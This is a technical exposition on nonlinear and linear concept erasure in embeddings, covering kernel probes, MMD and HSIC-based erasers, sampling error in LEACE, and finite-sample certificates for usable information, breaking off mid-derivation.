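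Whether a kernel is characteristic also depends on the region where the vectors lie. The sinc kernel, sin(x − y)/(x − y), responds only to a band of low frequencies, so it is not characteristic on the whole line. But *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet, 2010) shows that it is universal on every closed and bounded region. If the representations are bounded, an exact zero for the sinc kernel therefore implies that the distributions are equal.

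If X has the same distribution in every class, it is independent of Z. An exact certificate for Gaussian-kernel probes therefore covers neural networks, decision trees and anything else an attacker might use. It is much harder to obtain than a certificate for affine probes because it requires matching the full distributions of the classes, not only *d* averages.

Allowing a small tolerance ε doesn't help if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a characteristic kernel that depends only on x − y can approximate every continuous function that vanishes at infinity. The probe's score can therefore come arbitrarily close, on average, to the true log-odds of a binary concept (or to a capped version, where the log-odds are infinite). Log loss in nats never changes by more than the score does, so the lowest achievable loss is H(Z | X). For the Gaussian kernel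 without a limit on the weights, usable information therefore equals mutual information.

### What a limit on the weights adds

A certificate for Gaussian-kernel probes is specific to a restricted family only if it is approximate and limits the weights. The MMD then gives a simple bound. Log loss is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at the best constant predictor. For a binary concept with P(Z = 1) = *p*, the slope of that tangent in the direction *w* is −p(1 − p)⟨w, μ₁ − μ₀⟩. If ‖w‖ is at most B, it follows that

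$$I_V(X \to Z) \;\le\; p(1-p)\, B \cdot \mathrm{MMD} \quad \text{nats}.$$

Both B and the MMD depend on the kernel. For the four points, we can also calculate the usable information exactly. The best probe of length B is a multiple of the witness function, and it favours the right class by a score of B·MMD/2 at every corner. The table gives the resulting values in bits.

| γ | MMD | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 1,000 |
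|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same vectors. With the length of the weights limited to B = 1, a wide kernel (γ = 0.001) yields almost no information and a narrow one (γ = 1) yields nearly a third of a bit. A guarantee of "less than 0.002 bits for Gaussian-kernel probes with weights of length at most 1" would be true for the wide kernel and badly wrong for the narrow one.

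### Erasing a concept in kernel space

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to remove gender from word vectors by erasing it linearly in feature space. Their method extends R-LACE, the game between a projection and a linear predictor, to feature space. One player chooses a direction to project out, and the other chooses weights to predict the concept.

The feature space may be infinite-dimensional, but they prove that neither player loses anything by using only weighted sums of the training examples' features. This reduces the game to two lists of N numbers, where N is the number of training examples. The computation still grows as N⁴, which rules out more than a few hundred examples. They therefore replace each kernel with a 1,024-feature approximation, built by the Nyström method from the kernel's values on pairs of examples, and play the original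 linear game on these features.

The data were 15,000 words, half of them the most male-associated and half the most female-associated in a set of GloVe embeddings. Before erasure, probes with every kernel identified the gender association with more than 99% accuracy. A linear classifier on the erased features scored 50.59%, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common class.

That result concerns the erased features. As in the quadratic case, these usually aren't the features of any input vector. Under the Gaussian kernel, every input vector's features have length 1 because k(x, x) = 1. Projecting out a direction shortens any feature vector with a component along it, so no input vector has the shortened features.

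Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to get back to ordinary vectors. It takes the original vector and outputs one whose features are as close as possible to the erased features. The relative error averaged 1.8% and ranged from 0.45% to 7.9%.

They then trained new probes on the resulting vectors. Each row of the table is a kernel used for erasure. The "same kernel" column averages over several parameter settings, and the probe always used the same setting as the erasure. The other kernel probes used settings not used for erasure. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units.

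| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Equal mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

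Protection against the same kernel was often good but uneven. With the Gaussian kernel, the probe scored 49% at γ = 0.1, 68% at γ = 0.15 and 89% at γ = 0.2. With polynomial kernels, it scored between 49% and 93%.

Erasure gave almost no protection against most other probes. The neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser had used. Even a polynomial probe with different parameters reached 98% after polynomial erasure. Results for the linear kernel were almost identical to those for the polynomial and Gaussian kernels, so erasing in a nonlinear feature space added essentially no protection against a probe that the eraser had not targeted. The exceptions were the linear, sigmoid and equal-mixture probes, which scored between 49% and 65% throughout.

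The edits did little other damage. Erasure lowered the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate test on BERT vectors of biographies, erasure with the Gaussian kernel lowered the accuracy of a profession classifier from 76.9% to 74.2%. A standard measure of the association between gendered names and scientific or artistic fields fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, about as much with the linear kernel as with the others.

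### Why protection against one kernel does not transfer

Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesized that some kernel would capture gender completely, so that erasing gender in its feature space would prevent any probe from recovering it. They concluded that the results do not support this. Their explanation is that a different kernel, or the same kernel with different parameters, has different features, so removing a concept from one set of features does not necessarily remove it from another.

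An exact guarantee for a non-characteristic kernel covers a second kernel only if the first kernel's functions include, or can approximate, all of the second's. For example, a guarantee against cubic polynomials also covers quadratic ones, but not the other way round.

With the Gaussian kernel, however, exactly equal feature means in the population would make the edited vectors independent of gender, so the neural network would have scored at chance. Its 97% accuracy shows that the means still differed, even at γ = 0.1, where the same-kernel probe scored 49%. That probe was a support vector machine, which penalizes large weights, so it gains little from a small difference in means. The same happens with the four points when γ is small. The concept is fully present, but only a probe with large weights can recover it.

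The equal mixture of kernels supports this reading. Its functions include those of every kernel in the mixture, including the Gaussian, so exact erasure for the mixture would also have defeated every probe. The hypothesis about a single kernel is therefore true in theory for any characteristic kernel. In practice, removing one direction and then approximating the result with an ordinary vector did not achieve exact equality.

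Removing a direction isn't enough because a kernel eraser applies its feature map before erasing, while an attacker applies one to the vector the eraser releases. Akbari and colleagues note that erasing linearly in feature space would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian, in which case zero covariance leaves no other dependence. A released vector is protected only if its own kernel features have the same mean in every class, and no known closed-form method achieves this without discarding most of the representation.

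### Matching whole distributions

Later methods use a characteristic kernel to measure the dependence that remains after an edit, and train the eraser to reduce it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* trains an orthogonal projection to minimize the sum of the MMDs between all pairs of classes. Its kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels of different widths. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

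With a characteristic kernel and a fixed projection, a population MMD of zero between classes implies that the projected representation is independent of the concept. This does not guarantee that a suitable projection exists. If one class is more spread out in every direction, no nonzero projection can make the MMD zero, just as none can match the covariances. Training also minimizes an estimate from batches of examples, and a small estimate need not mean a small difference in class means. A better variant therefore applies an orthogonal version of LEACE first, which makes linear guardedness exact on the fitting sample. The evidence for protection against nonlinear probes still comes only from tests.

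On GloVe vectors, the variant that starts with LEACE kept 125 of 300 dimensions and reduced a neural network's accuracy at distinguishing male- from female-associated words from 100% to 51.8%. On tweets, a network still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy (chance is 50%) when the projection kept only 15 dimensions. A classifier's accuracy on the tweets' sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. The paper acknowledges that a linear projection may have to remove a large part of the space to erase a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

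Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a neural encoder. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), the squared size of the covariance between the kernel features of X and those of Z. For a binary concept in one-hot form, HSIC equals 2[p(1 − p)·MMD]², so it is zero exactly when the MMD is. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

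1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the original representation, the previous round's representation and, if available, the labels of a task.
2. Compute kernel features of the encoder's output, and keep the combinations that covary most with the information worth preserving, subject to zero covariance with the concept on the sample. These combinations are the input for the next round.

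An HSIC of zero with characteristic kernels provably implies independence. The constraint in the second step also makes its output linearly guarded on the fitting sample. Akbari and colleagues say that Obliviator "achieves nonlinear guardedness", but the evidence is experimental, because no theorem shows that training brings the population HSIC to zero. On three datasets, the most accurate of several nonlinear probes scored close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. With the best earlier method in each comparison, probe accuracy stayed between 8 and 14 points above that level. When Akbari and colleagues made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in the data used for erasure, the method lost more accuracy on sentiment, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC.

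Simai and colleagues also penalize HSIC with the concept, but rely on their decoder's reconstruction of X to preserve information. Their theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, independence and discrete variables. It also assumes that X is an invertible function of the concept and of other content independent of the concept. For imperfect training, they prove that, under a smoothness condition, a small reconstruction error means that the other content can be recovered with a small error. This second result does not require independence, and it concerns only what the edited vector preserves, so it does not limit what a probe can learn about the concept.

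An experiment on simulated data gradually increased how much the other content depended on the concept. Throughout, a neural probe stayed near chance at predicting the concept, and the edited vector lost only the part of the other content that was tied to the concept. Real representations probably fall within this range, since attributes such as profession and gender are correlated.

The next table compares the three methods on erasing gender from BERT vectors of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time. The first three rows come from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* and the rest from Simai and colleagues. The two papers used different test probes, so small differences between their results mean little.

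| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Reconstruction with independence | about 56% | about 74% |

Reconstruction preserved far more information about professions at a similar level of gender accuracy. For both Obliviator and the new method, the researchers reported whichever of five training runs best balanced erasure and usefulness, which favours both methods in the comparison.

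Simai and colleagues chose a network with five hidden layers as their main test probe because it was the strongest in their search. They then tried three others: a network with four layers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each vector by its most similar training examples. On biographies, these recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On a dataset of tweets with balanced race labels, the four-layer network scored 52.9%, the support vector machine 56.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. An auditor using only the four-layer network would have missed more than half of the leakage found by the nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest of the three.

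They also tested for independence without training a probe, by computing HSIC on held-out data and comparing it with its values after randomly shuffling the concept labels. If the edited vectors were independent of race, this test should wrongly reject independence in about 5% of samples.

| Examples per sample | Rejections, tweets labelled for mentions | Rejections, tweets labelled for sentiment |
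|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For unedited BERT vectors, the test rejected independence in all 20 samples at every size. Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on the first dataset and 67 on the second. But the test still rejected independence for the edited vectors in 13 and 10 of 20 samples, far more than chance would produce. The edited vectors therefore still depend on race, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them. A test on 1,000 examples would not have detected this dependence.

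## Does exact zero on the fitting sample hold on new data?

Exact zero on the fitting sample holds only approximately on new data. A fitted eraser makes the class means exactly equal in its fitting sample, so a linear probe trained and scored on that sample always performs at chance. But the eraser is computed from estimated means and covariances, so a small difference between the class means usually remains in the population, and a linear probe can use it.

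### How much is left

Take a binary concept with balanced classes, and choose coordinates in which the covariance matrix within each class is the identity. Every direction then has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Let δ be the difference between the class means in the population, and let δ̂ be its estimate from *n* independent examples. The estimate has a random error ξ:

$$\hat\delta = \delta + \xi.$$

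Each class has *n*/2 examples, so each coordinate of a class mean has variance 2/n, and each coordinate of ξ has variance 4/n.

In these coordinates, LEACE acts as an orthogonal projection P that removes δ̂. Since Pδ̂ = 0, the population difference after erasure is

$$P\delta = P(\hat\delta - \xi) = -P\xi .$$

The original signal has dropped out, and only the estimation error remains. If the signal is strong, δ̂ points almost exactly along δ. P then removes one of the *d* coordinates of ξ and keeps the other *d* − 1, so

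$$\|P\delta\|^2 \approx \frac{4(d-1)}{n}.$$

He and colleagues give the same result for a concept whose share of positive examples is *p*. The squared difference is then about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), which equals 4(d − 1)/n when *p* = 1/2 and is about five times as large when *p* = 5%.

The approximation holds only when ‖δ‖ is much larger than ‖ξ‖. For a weaker concept, the angle between δ and δ̂ matters, and erasure leaves a squared difference of about ab/(a + b), where *a* is the original squared difference and *b* is 4(d − 1)/n. If *a* = *b*, erasure removes only about half of the squared difference. If the population means were equal before erasure, they stay equal.

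Errors in the estimated covariance matrix do not make this worse for the best linear probe. They change where LEACE moves the points, but not which direction it removes. A linear probe with no penalty on its weights does equally well after any projection that removes the same direction.

The table applies the formula to vectors with 768 coordinates, assuming a strong concept and Gaussian classes. If the class means are *r* standard deviations apart, the best linear rule puts its threshold halfway between them and is right with probability Φ(r/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

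| Fitting sample | Difference left, in standard deviations | Accuracy of the best linear rule | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 81% | 0.40 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 61% | 0.053 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 53% | 0.0055 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 | 51% | 0.00055 bits |

When the remaining difference is small, the usable information for affine probes is about p(1 − p)r²/2 nats. Substituting the formula for *r*² gives

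$$I_V(X \to Z) \approx \frac{d-1}{2n} \text{ nats.}$$

The share *p* cancels. A rare concept leaves a larger difference in means than a common one, but about the same usable information.

Halving the difference takes four times as much data. Using more data is often practical because, as *LEACE* points out, a program can update the means and covariances as vectors arrive, without storing them all.

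### What held-out probes find

He and colleagues compared probes on the fitting sample with probes on new data. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", and took 768-coordinate vectors from four image models. They ran 85 experiments per model, erasing one attribute at a time, and repeated each experiment over five folds. In each fold, they used about 58% of the photographs to fit the eraser, 14% to train the attackers and 20% to test them. No person appeared in more than one of these groups.

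A linear probe trained and scored on the fitting photographs had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every experiment. Linear attackers trained and tested on photographs of other people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, so the erasure was close to complete for linear probes on new people, but not exact.

These results are about what the formula predicts. For an eraser fitted on roughly 93,000 photographs, it predicts that the best linear score would have an AUROC of 0.55 for a balanced attribute and 0.62 for one with 5% positive examples. He and colleagues note that a trained attacker will do worse, because it has to estimate the remaining direction from its own data.

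We can work out how much worse. Suppose an attacker has *m* examples and uses the difference between their class means as its weights. Its estimate also has a random error, and its score separates the classes by only

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n}}$$

times the full amount. In the CelebA experiments *m* was a quarter of *n*, so the factor is 0.45. The predicted AUROC falls to 0.52 for a balanced attribute and 0.55 for one with 5% positives. The measured averages are towards the top of this range. This may be because the formula assumes independent examples, while CelebA has about 20 photographs per person.

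The same factor shows how much a held-out probe can understate the leak. In the earlier 768-coordinate case, with an eraser fitted on 10,000 examples, an attacker trained on 2,500 would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 61% for the best linear rule. An attacker with more training data would come closer to 61%.

Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) found more leakage in text embeddings in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* They used LEACE to remove information about the documents' language or source, froze the eraser, and trained new linear probes on held-out documents. Before erasure, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on every corpus.

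| Corpus | Documents | Concept | Held-out AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 856 | Language | 0.649 |
| CAP | 3,208 | Source | 0.658 |
| SCOTUS | 7,506 | Source | 0.615 |
| SwiLTra | 8,352 | Language | 0.577 |
| Fedlex | 8,352 | Language | 0.644 |
| Bills and tweets | 9,933 | Source | 0.609 |

The two smallest corpora leaked the most, as we would expect. But the number of coordinates and the size of the corpus do not fully determine how much a corpus leaks. SwiLTra and Fedlex have the same number of documents in the same three languages, and their vectors came from the same embedding model, yet their results differ by 0.067.

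Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, erased the difference between pairs of image categories, such as cats and dogs, from vectors with 512 coordinates. On held-out data, an attacker using a linear classifier still told the categories apart with 58.5% to 59.8% accuracy. Their main experiments used 4,000 examples to fit the eraser and another 4,000 to train the attacker. For samples of that size, the formulas above predict 60% accuracy for the attacker and 64% for the best linear rule.

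The formula predicts only a small error on new data when there are few coordinates. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) applied LEACE to a toy network with four hidden coordinates. On new inputs, the network's own output for the erased feature had an AUROC of 0.502, close to chance. This is consistent with the formula, but it tests only one score, not the best linear probe.

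The hospital example gives the clearest evidence that sampling error causes the leak. He and colleagues tried a variant of LEACE that equalizes the means separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. They tested whether a logistic-regression attacker, given the diagnosis, could detect chest tubes. The results below are for vectors from an image model trained on chest X-rays.

| Eraser fitted on | AUROC, no collapsed lung | AUROC, collapsed lung |
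|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 0.651 | 0.594 |
| The released vectors themselves | 0.502 | 0.483 |

Fitting the eraser on the released vectors removed essentially all of the leak that this attacker could use. The leak on new patients was larger among those without a collapsed lung, probably because the fitting sample had only about 100 images of such patients with a chest tube.

A hospital that releases a fixed, fully labelled dataset can therefore fit the eraser on exactly those vectors. This makes the class means exactly equal in the release, but not necessarily in data from patients who arrive later.

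### Keep the certification sample separate

The certification sample must exclude every example used to fit the eraser. Splitting the data only when training the probe is not enough.

Suppose we fit the eraser on all 10,000 examples, split them into two halves with the same class balance, train a probe on one half and test it on the other. The class means are equal over the whole sample, so any difference between them in the first half appears with the opposite sign in the second. A probe that learns this difference will be wrong more often than right on the second half. With 768 coordinates and a strong concept, it would score about 39%, although the best linear rule is right 61% of the time on new data. An analyst could easily mistake the low score for proof that the eraser left nothing of the concept.

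Brain-imaging researchers face a similar problem when they remove the effects of age and brain size before predicting a person's sex from a scan. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared estimating the correction from all the data with estimating it only from the training part of each cross-validation split. Using only the training part gave accuracy estimates closer to the performance on new data.

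The eraser also has to be final before anyone looks at the certification sample. If we try twenty erasers on that sample and keep the one whose probe scores closest to chance, that eraser will look better than it is, as in the MANCE experiments.

We should split the data by person or source, not by individual example. Part of the eraser's estimation error comes from the particular people in the fitting sample. If the same people appear in the certification sample, the test will miss some of that error and underestimate the leak. Kiepura and colleagues kept documents about the same item together, and He and colleagues split their data by person or patient for this reason.

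Repeated examples from the same person also make the fitting sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose each person contributes *q* photographs, all with the same label, and any two photographs of a person have correlation ρ in every coordinate. The variance of the class means is then

$$1 + (q-1)\rho$$

times as large as for independent photographs. With 500 people, 20 photographs each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8. The 10,000 photographs are then worth about 2,100 independent ones, and the best linear rule in the 768-coordinate example would be right 73% of the time instead of 61%.

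The certification sample has sampling error too. Even if the population means are equal, the means in a sample of *m* balanced examples will have a squared difference of about 4d/m in the same coordinates. A nonzero difference in the certification sample therefore does not prove a leak. A certificate has to allow for this error across the whole family of probes at once, as uniform bounds do.

### Rounding error

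An eraser can fail even on its own fitting sample if the computer rounds too coarsely. Sharma and Khattar fitted LEACE in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent then scored about 51%, which looked like successful erasure. But a single-precision ridge classifier, which solves directly for its weights, scored between 83% and 96% on the same vectors.

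LEACE should remove all variation along one direction, but rounding left a tiny trace of the concept there, with almost no other variation to obscure it. The direct solver could amplify this trace with very large weights, as a probe can after steering at a strength of 0.99. Gradient descent did not reach such weights in the training it had.

When Sharma and Khattar used double precision for both the eraser and the ridge classifier, accuracy fell to about 51%. Three coarser number formats gave the same result, but apparently only by accident, because their larger rounding errors scrambled the trace, so this is not a reason to use them. Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting erasers in double precision and testing them with a classifier that solves for its weights directly. He et al. also used double precision for all their eraser and covariance computations.

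However, double precision does not reduce sampling error. Sharma and Khattar found 58.5% to 59.8% accuracy on held-out data with an eraser fitted in double precision.

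## How can a finite sample bound a whole family of probes?

We can use a finite sample to bound how well a whole family of probes performs by computing the lowest loss any probe in the family can reach on that sample, then allowing for sampling error. Testing one trained probe on the sample only measures how well that probe performs.

Suppose the eraser is final and we have a certification sample of N independent labelled examples. Write L(f) for a probe's expected log loss in the population, in nats, and L̂(f) for its average log loss on the sample. If the probe was trained on other data and its losses lie in an interval of width W, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

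$$L(f) \;\ge\; \hat L(f) - W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With W = 5, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.06 nats, so a held-out score measures the tested probe quite precisely. But it does not show how far this probe is from the best one. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning and a New Characterization of Rademacher Complexity* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) points out this problem for learning algorithms in general.

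A certificate requires a lower bound on L(f\*), where f\* is the probe in the family with the lowest population loss L. Nobody has trained f\* or knows which probe it is.

### The theorem

Xu and colleagues bound the difference between the usable information in the population and in a sample. The sample version, Î, replaces both expectations in the definition with sample averages. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that every log probability lies between −B and B. Then, for any δ below 0.5, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

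$$\big|I_V(X \to Z) - \hat I_V(X \to Z)\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For a concept with discrete classes, log probabilities are never positive, so the assumption means that every probe gives every class a probability of at least e^(−B). Limiting the probes' weights ensures this if the representations are bounded. For example, if the log-odds for a binary concept stay between −5 and 5, the smallest possible probability is 0.7% and B is about 5.

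The other term contains the *Rademacher complexity* of the family's log losses,

$$\mathfrak{R}_N = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f \in V}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i \ln f[X_i](Z_i)\right|,$$

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of everything else. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain the idea with a random split. Divide the sample at random into two halves and look for the probe whose average loss differs most between them. If even that probe has nearly the same loss on both halves, the sample losses are reliable for the whole family. Giving one half the sign +1 and the other −1 turns the difference into a sum like the one above.

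For many families, the complexity shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But if a family can fit every pattern of signs, its complexity stays near B/2 however large the sample is, and the margin never becomes small.

The theorem connects the two versions of guardedness that Ravfogel and colleagues defined. If an eraser is fixed in advance and ε-guards the certification sample, it also guards the population, with a tolerance of ε plus the margin. The theorem requires bounded log probabilities, but those of log-linear probes with unlimited weights are unbounded.

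### The proof

The first step is *concentration*. Let Φ be the largest difference, over all probes in the family, between population loss and sample loss. Replacing one example changes every sample average by at most 2B/N, so it changes Φ by at most 2B/N. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any function of the sample with this property. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Phi \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\Phi] + B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

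The second step, *symmetrisation*, bounds E[Φ], the expected value of Φ. It introduces a second independent sample of the same size. A probe's population loss is its expected average loss on this second sample, so by Jensen's inequality, E[Φ] is at most the expected value of the largest difference between a probe's average losses on the two samples.

We pair each example in one sample with the corresponding example in the other. Swapping the two examples in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's contribution but does not change the joint distribution of the two samples. We can therefore multiply each pair's contribution by a random sign. The triangle inequality splits the result into two sums, one for each sample, and the expected maximum of each is the Rademacher complexity, so E[Φ] ≤ 2ℜ_N.

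The last step compares the two minima. Let f̂ be the member of the family with the lowest sample loss. By definition, L̂(f̂) ≤ L̂(f\*) and L(f\*) ≤ L(f̂), so

$$L(f^*) - \hat L(f^*) \;\le\; L(f^*) - \hat L(\hat f) \;\le\; L(\hat f) - \hat L(\hat f).$$

The middle expression is the difference between the lowest population loss and the lowest sample loss. The outer expressions each concern a single probe, so both lie between −Φ and Φ, and the middle one must too. (If no member attains the minimum, the argument works with members that come arbitrarily close.)

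The same three steps apply to probes that read the null input. Their complexity is no larger because of optional ignorance. Each of the two bounds fails with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and adding their margins gives the theorem.

### An upper bound needs only one side

A certificate has to rule out only one kind of error, a population minimum far below the sample minimum. The left-hand inequality above is enough for this. Rearranged, it becomes

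$$L(f^*) \;\ge\; \hat L(\hat f) - \big[\hat L(f^*) - L(f^*)\big].$$

The bracket involves only f\*. We do not know which probe f\* is, but it depends on the population and not on the certification sample. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to it, as it does to any probe chosen in advance, so we do not need a Rademacher complexity term.

The baseline can be handled in the same way. Choose a constant predictor *g* before looking at the certification sample, for example by using the class frequencies in the fitting sample. Its population loss is at least H(Z), so the usable information is at most L(g) − L(f\*). If the difference between the two losses on an example always lies in an interval of width W, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

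$$I_V(X \to Z) \;\le\; \hat L(g) - \min_{f \in V}\hat L(f) + W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

In the example of four points in the plane, suppose affine log-odds are limited to between −5 and 5 and *g* gives each class a probability of 1/2. The loss of *g* is always ln 2, and an affine probe's loss varies over an interval of width 5. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.06 nats. The best affine probe on the sample will typically gain less than 0.001 nats by fitting noise, so the certificate is about 0.06 nats, or 0.09 bits, when the true value is zero. In the two-sided theorem, the term containing B would by itself be 0.27 nats at the same confidence.

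Complexity still matters because a rich family can fit the noise in the labels, which pushes its lowest sample loss well below L(f\*). The certificate is then still valid but too large to be useful. The right-hand inequality and the symmetrisation step limit this gap to 2ℜ_N plus a deviation term, so a family's complexity largely determines how many examples are needed for a small bound.

Textbook generalization bounds usually address the opposite error. For losses between 0 and 1, Bandeira and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no member's population loss exceeds its sample loss by more than

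$$2\,\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Anyone who deploys a trained classifier needs this kind of bound, because training selects a member whose sample loss is misleadingly low, and the complexity term corrects for that selection. The choice of f\* doesn't depend on the sample, so a certificate can omit the term.

The argument fails if the eraser was fitted on the same examples, since f\* would then depend on them. A uniform bound can still cover an affine eraser followed by an affine probe, because the combination is an affine function of the original vector. But the bound's margin shrinks only as 1/√N, whereas the leak left by LEACE shrinks as 1/N, so a separate certification sample is usually a better use of data.

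Gollakota and colleagues prove that complexity also limits other methods, at least for classification error. They study algorithms that first test the data and, if the data pass, return a classifier whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class. The data must pass when the inputs follow a specified distribution, such as a Gaussian. The held-out error of such a classifier would bound the error of the whole class. If the complexity is still at least 5ε with M examples, any such algorithm needs at least on the order of √M examples.

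Ordinary learning does not require uniform convergence, so finding a good classifier can be easier than proving that no better one exists. For example, algorithms can learn convex sets from Gaussian data without uniform convergence.

### A worked example and its constants

Xu and colleagues calculate the margin for a real-valued concept and a linear probe. The probe predicts a normal distribution with mean w·x + b and variance 1, so its log loss is

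$$\tfrac12\,(z - w\cdot x - b)^2 + \tfrac12\ln 2\pi .$$

Suppose ‖x‖ is at most k_x, |z| is at most k_z, and the vector (w, b) has length at most 1. With M = (k_x + k_z)² + ln 2π, they state the margin as

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{4N}}\left(1 + 4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right).$$

If k_x = k_z = 1 and δ = 0.025, which gives 95% confidence, then M is 5.84. The margin is 0.35 nats with 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 nats takes about 12 million examples.

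The proof does not quite lead to this formula. It bounds the Rademacher complexity by M/√(4N), which the theorem multiplies by 4, so the 1 inside the brackets should be a 4. It also overlooks *b* when it bounds the size of w·x + b, so its limit of k_x should be √(k_x² + 1). On the other hand, it uses M as the limit on log probabilities when its own calculation gives M/2. Making all three corrections barely changes the numbers.

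| Bound, at 95% confidence | Margin with 10,000 examples | Examples for a margin of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, as published | 0.35 nats | 12 million |
| Two-sided, constants corrected | 0.36 nats | 13 million |
| One-sided, from Hoeffding's inequality | 0.06 nats | 360,000 |

A margin of 0.35 nats is large here because usable information for these probes is at most 0.5 nats. It equals half the variance that the best probe explains, and |z| is at most 1. With fewer than about 4,800 examples, the published margin alone exceeds 0.5 nats, so the bound is vacuous.

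The one-sided bound needs far less data because it does not guard against errors that would make the certificate too cautious. The table lists only the margins. The full certificate also includes the best probe's gain on the sample, part of which may be noise.

### The sample minimum has to be the true minimum

All these bounds use the lowest loss that any member of the family reaches on the sample. Training may end at a higher loss, and if we use that loss instead of the minimum, we underestimate the usable information. The margin does not correct for this because it covers only sampling error.

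For example, let Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let X equal Z, and let the probe's log-odds be *w*X with *w* between −5 and 5. The best probe has *w* = 5, and the usable information is 0.69 nats, nearly the full bit. If a programming error leaves *w* at 0, the trained probe does no better than the constant. With a million examples the one-sided margin is 0.006 nats, so an analyst would certify less than 0.01 nats of usable information for a concept that a probe in the family can recover almost perfectly. More data would make this false bound smaller.

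The error can be subtler. In Sharma and Khattar's rounding experiments, gradient descent missed a signal that a direct solver found, even though both searched over linear probes.

The remedy is to bound the *optimisation error*, the difference between the trained probe's sample loss and the lowest sample loss in the family. If ε_opt is an upper bound on this error and f_t is the trained probe, the certificate becomes

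$$I_V(X \to Z) \;\le\; \hat L(g) - \hat L(f_t) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

### Duality gaps for convex families

For convex families, optimisation theory gives a way to compute ε_opt. Each minimisation problem has a *dual*, a maximisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A *duality gap* is the difference between the loss a training run has reached and such a lower bound. The optimisation error can't be larger than this gap.

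Logistic probes show how this works. Let *z* be +1 or −1, append a 1 to each representation to form x̃ = (x, 1), and write the log-odds as s(x) = θ·x̃, with ‖θ‖ at most C. Let h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. The log loss can then be written as a maximum:

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-zs}\big) = \max_{0 \le a \le 1}\big[h(a) - a\,z\,s\big].$$

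Choose any number aᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example. Whatever the probe, its loss on example *i* is at least h(aᵢ) − aᵢzᵢs(xᵢ). Averaging over the sample and taking the worst case over θ gives

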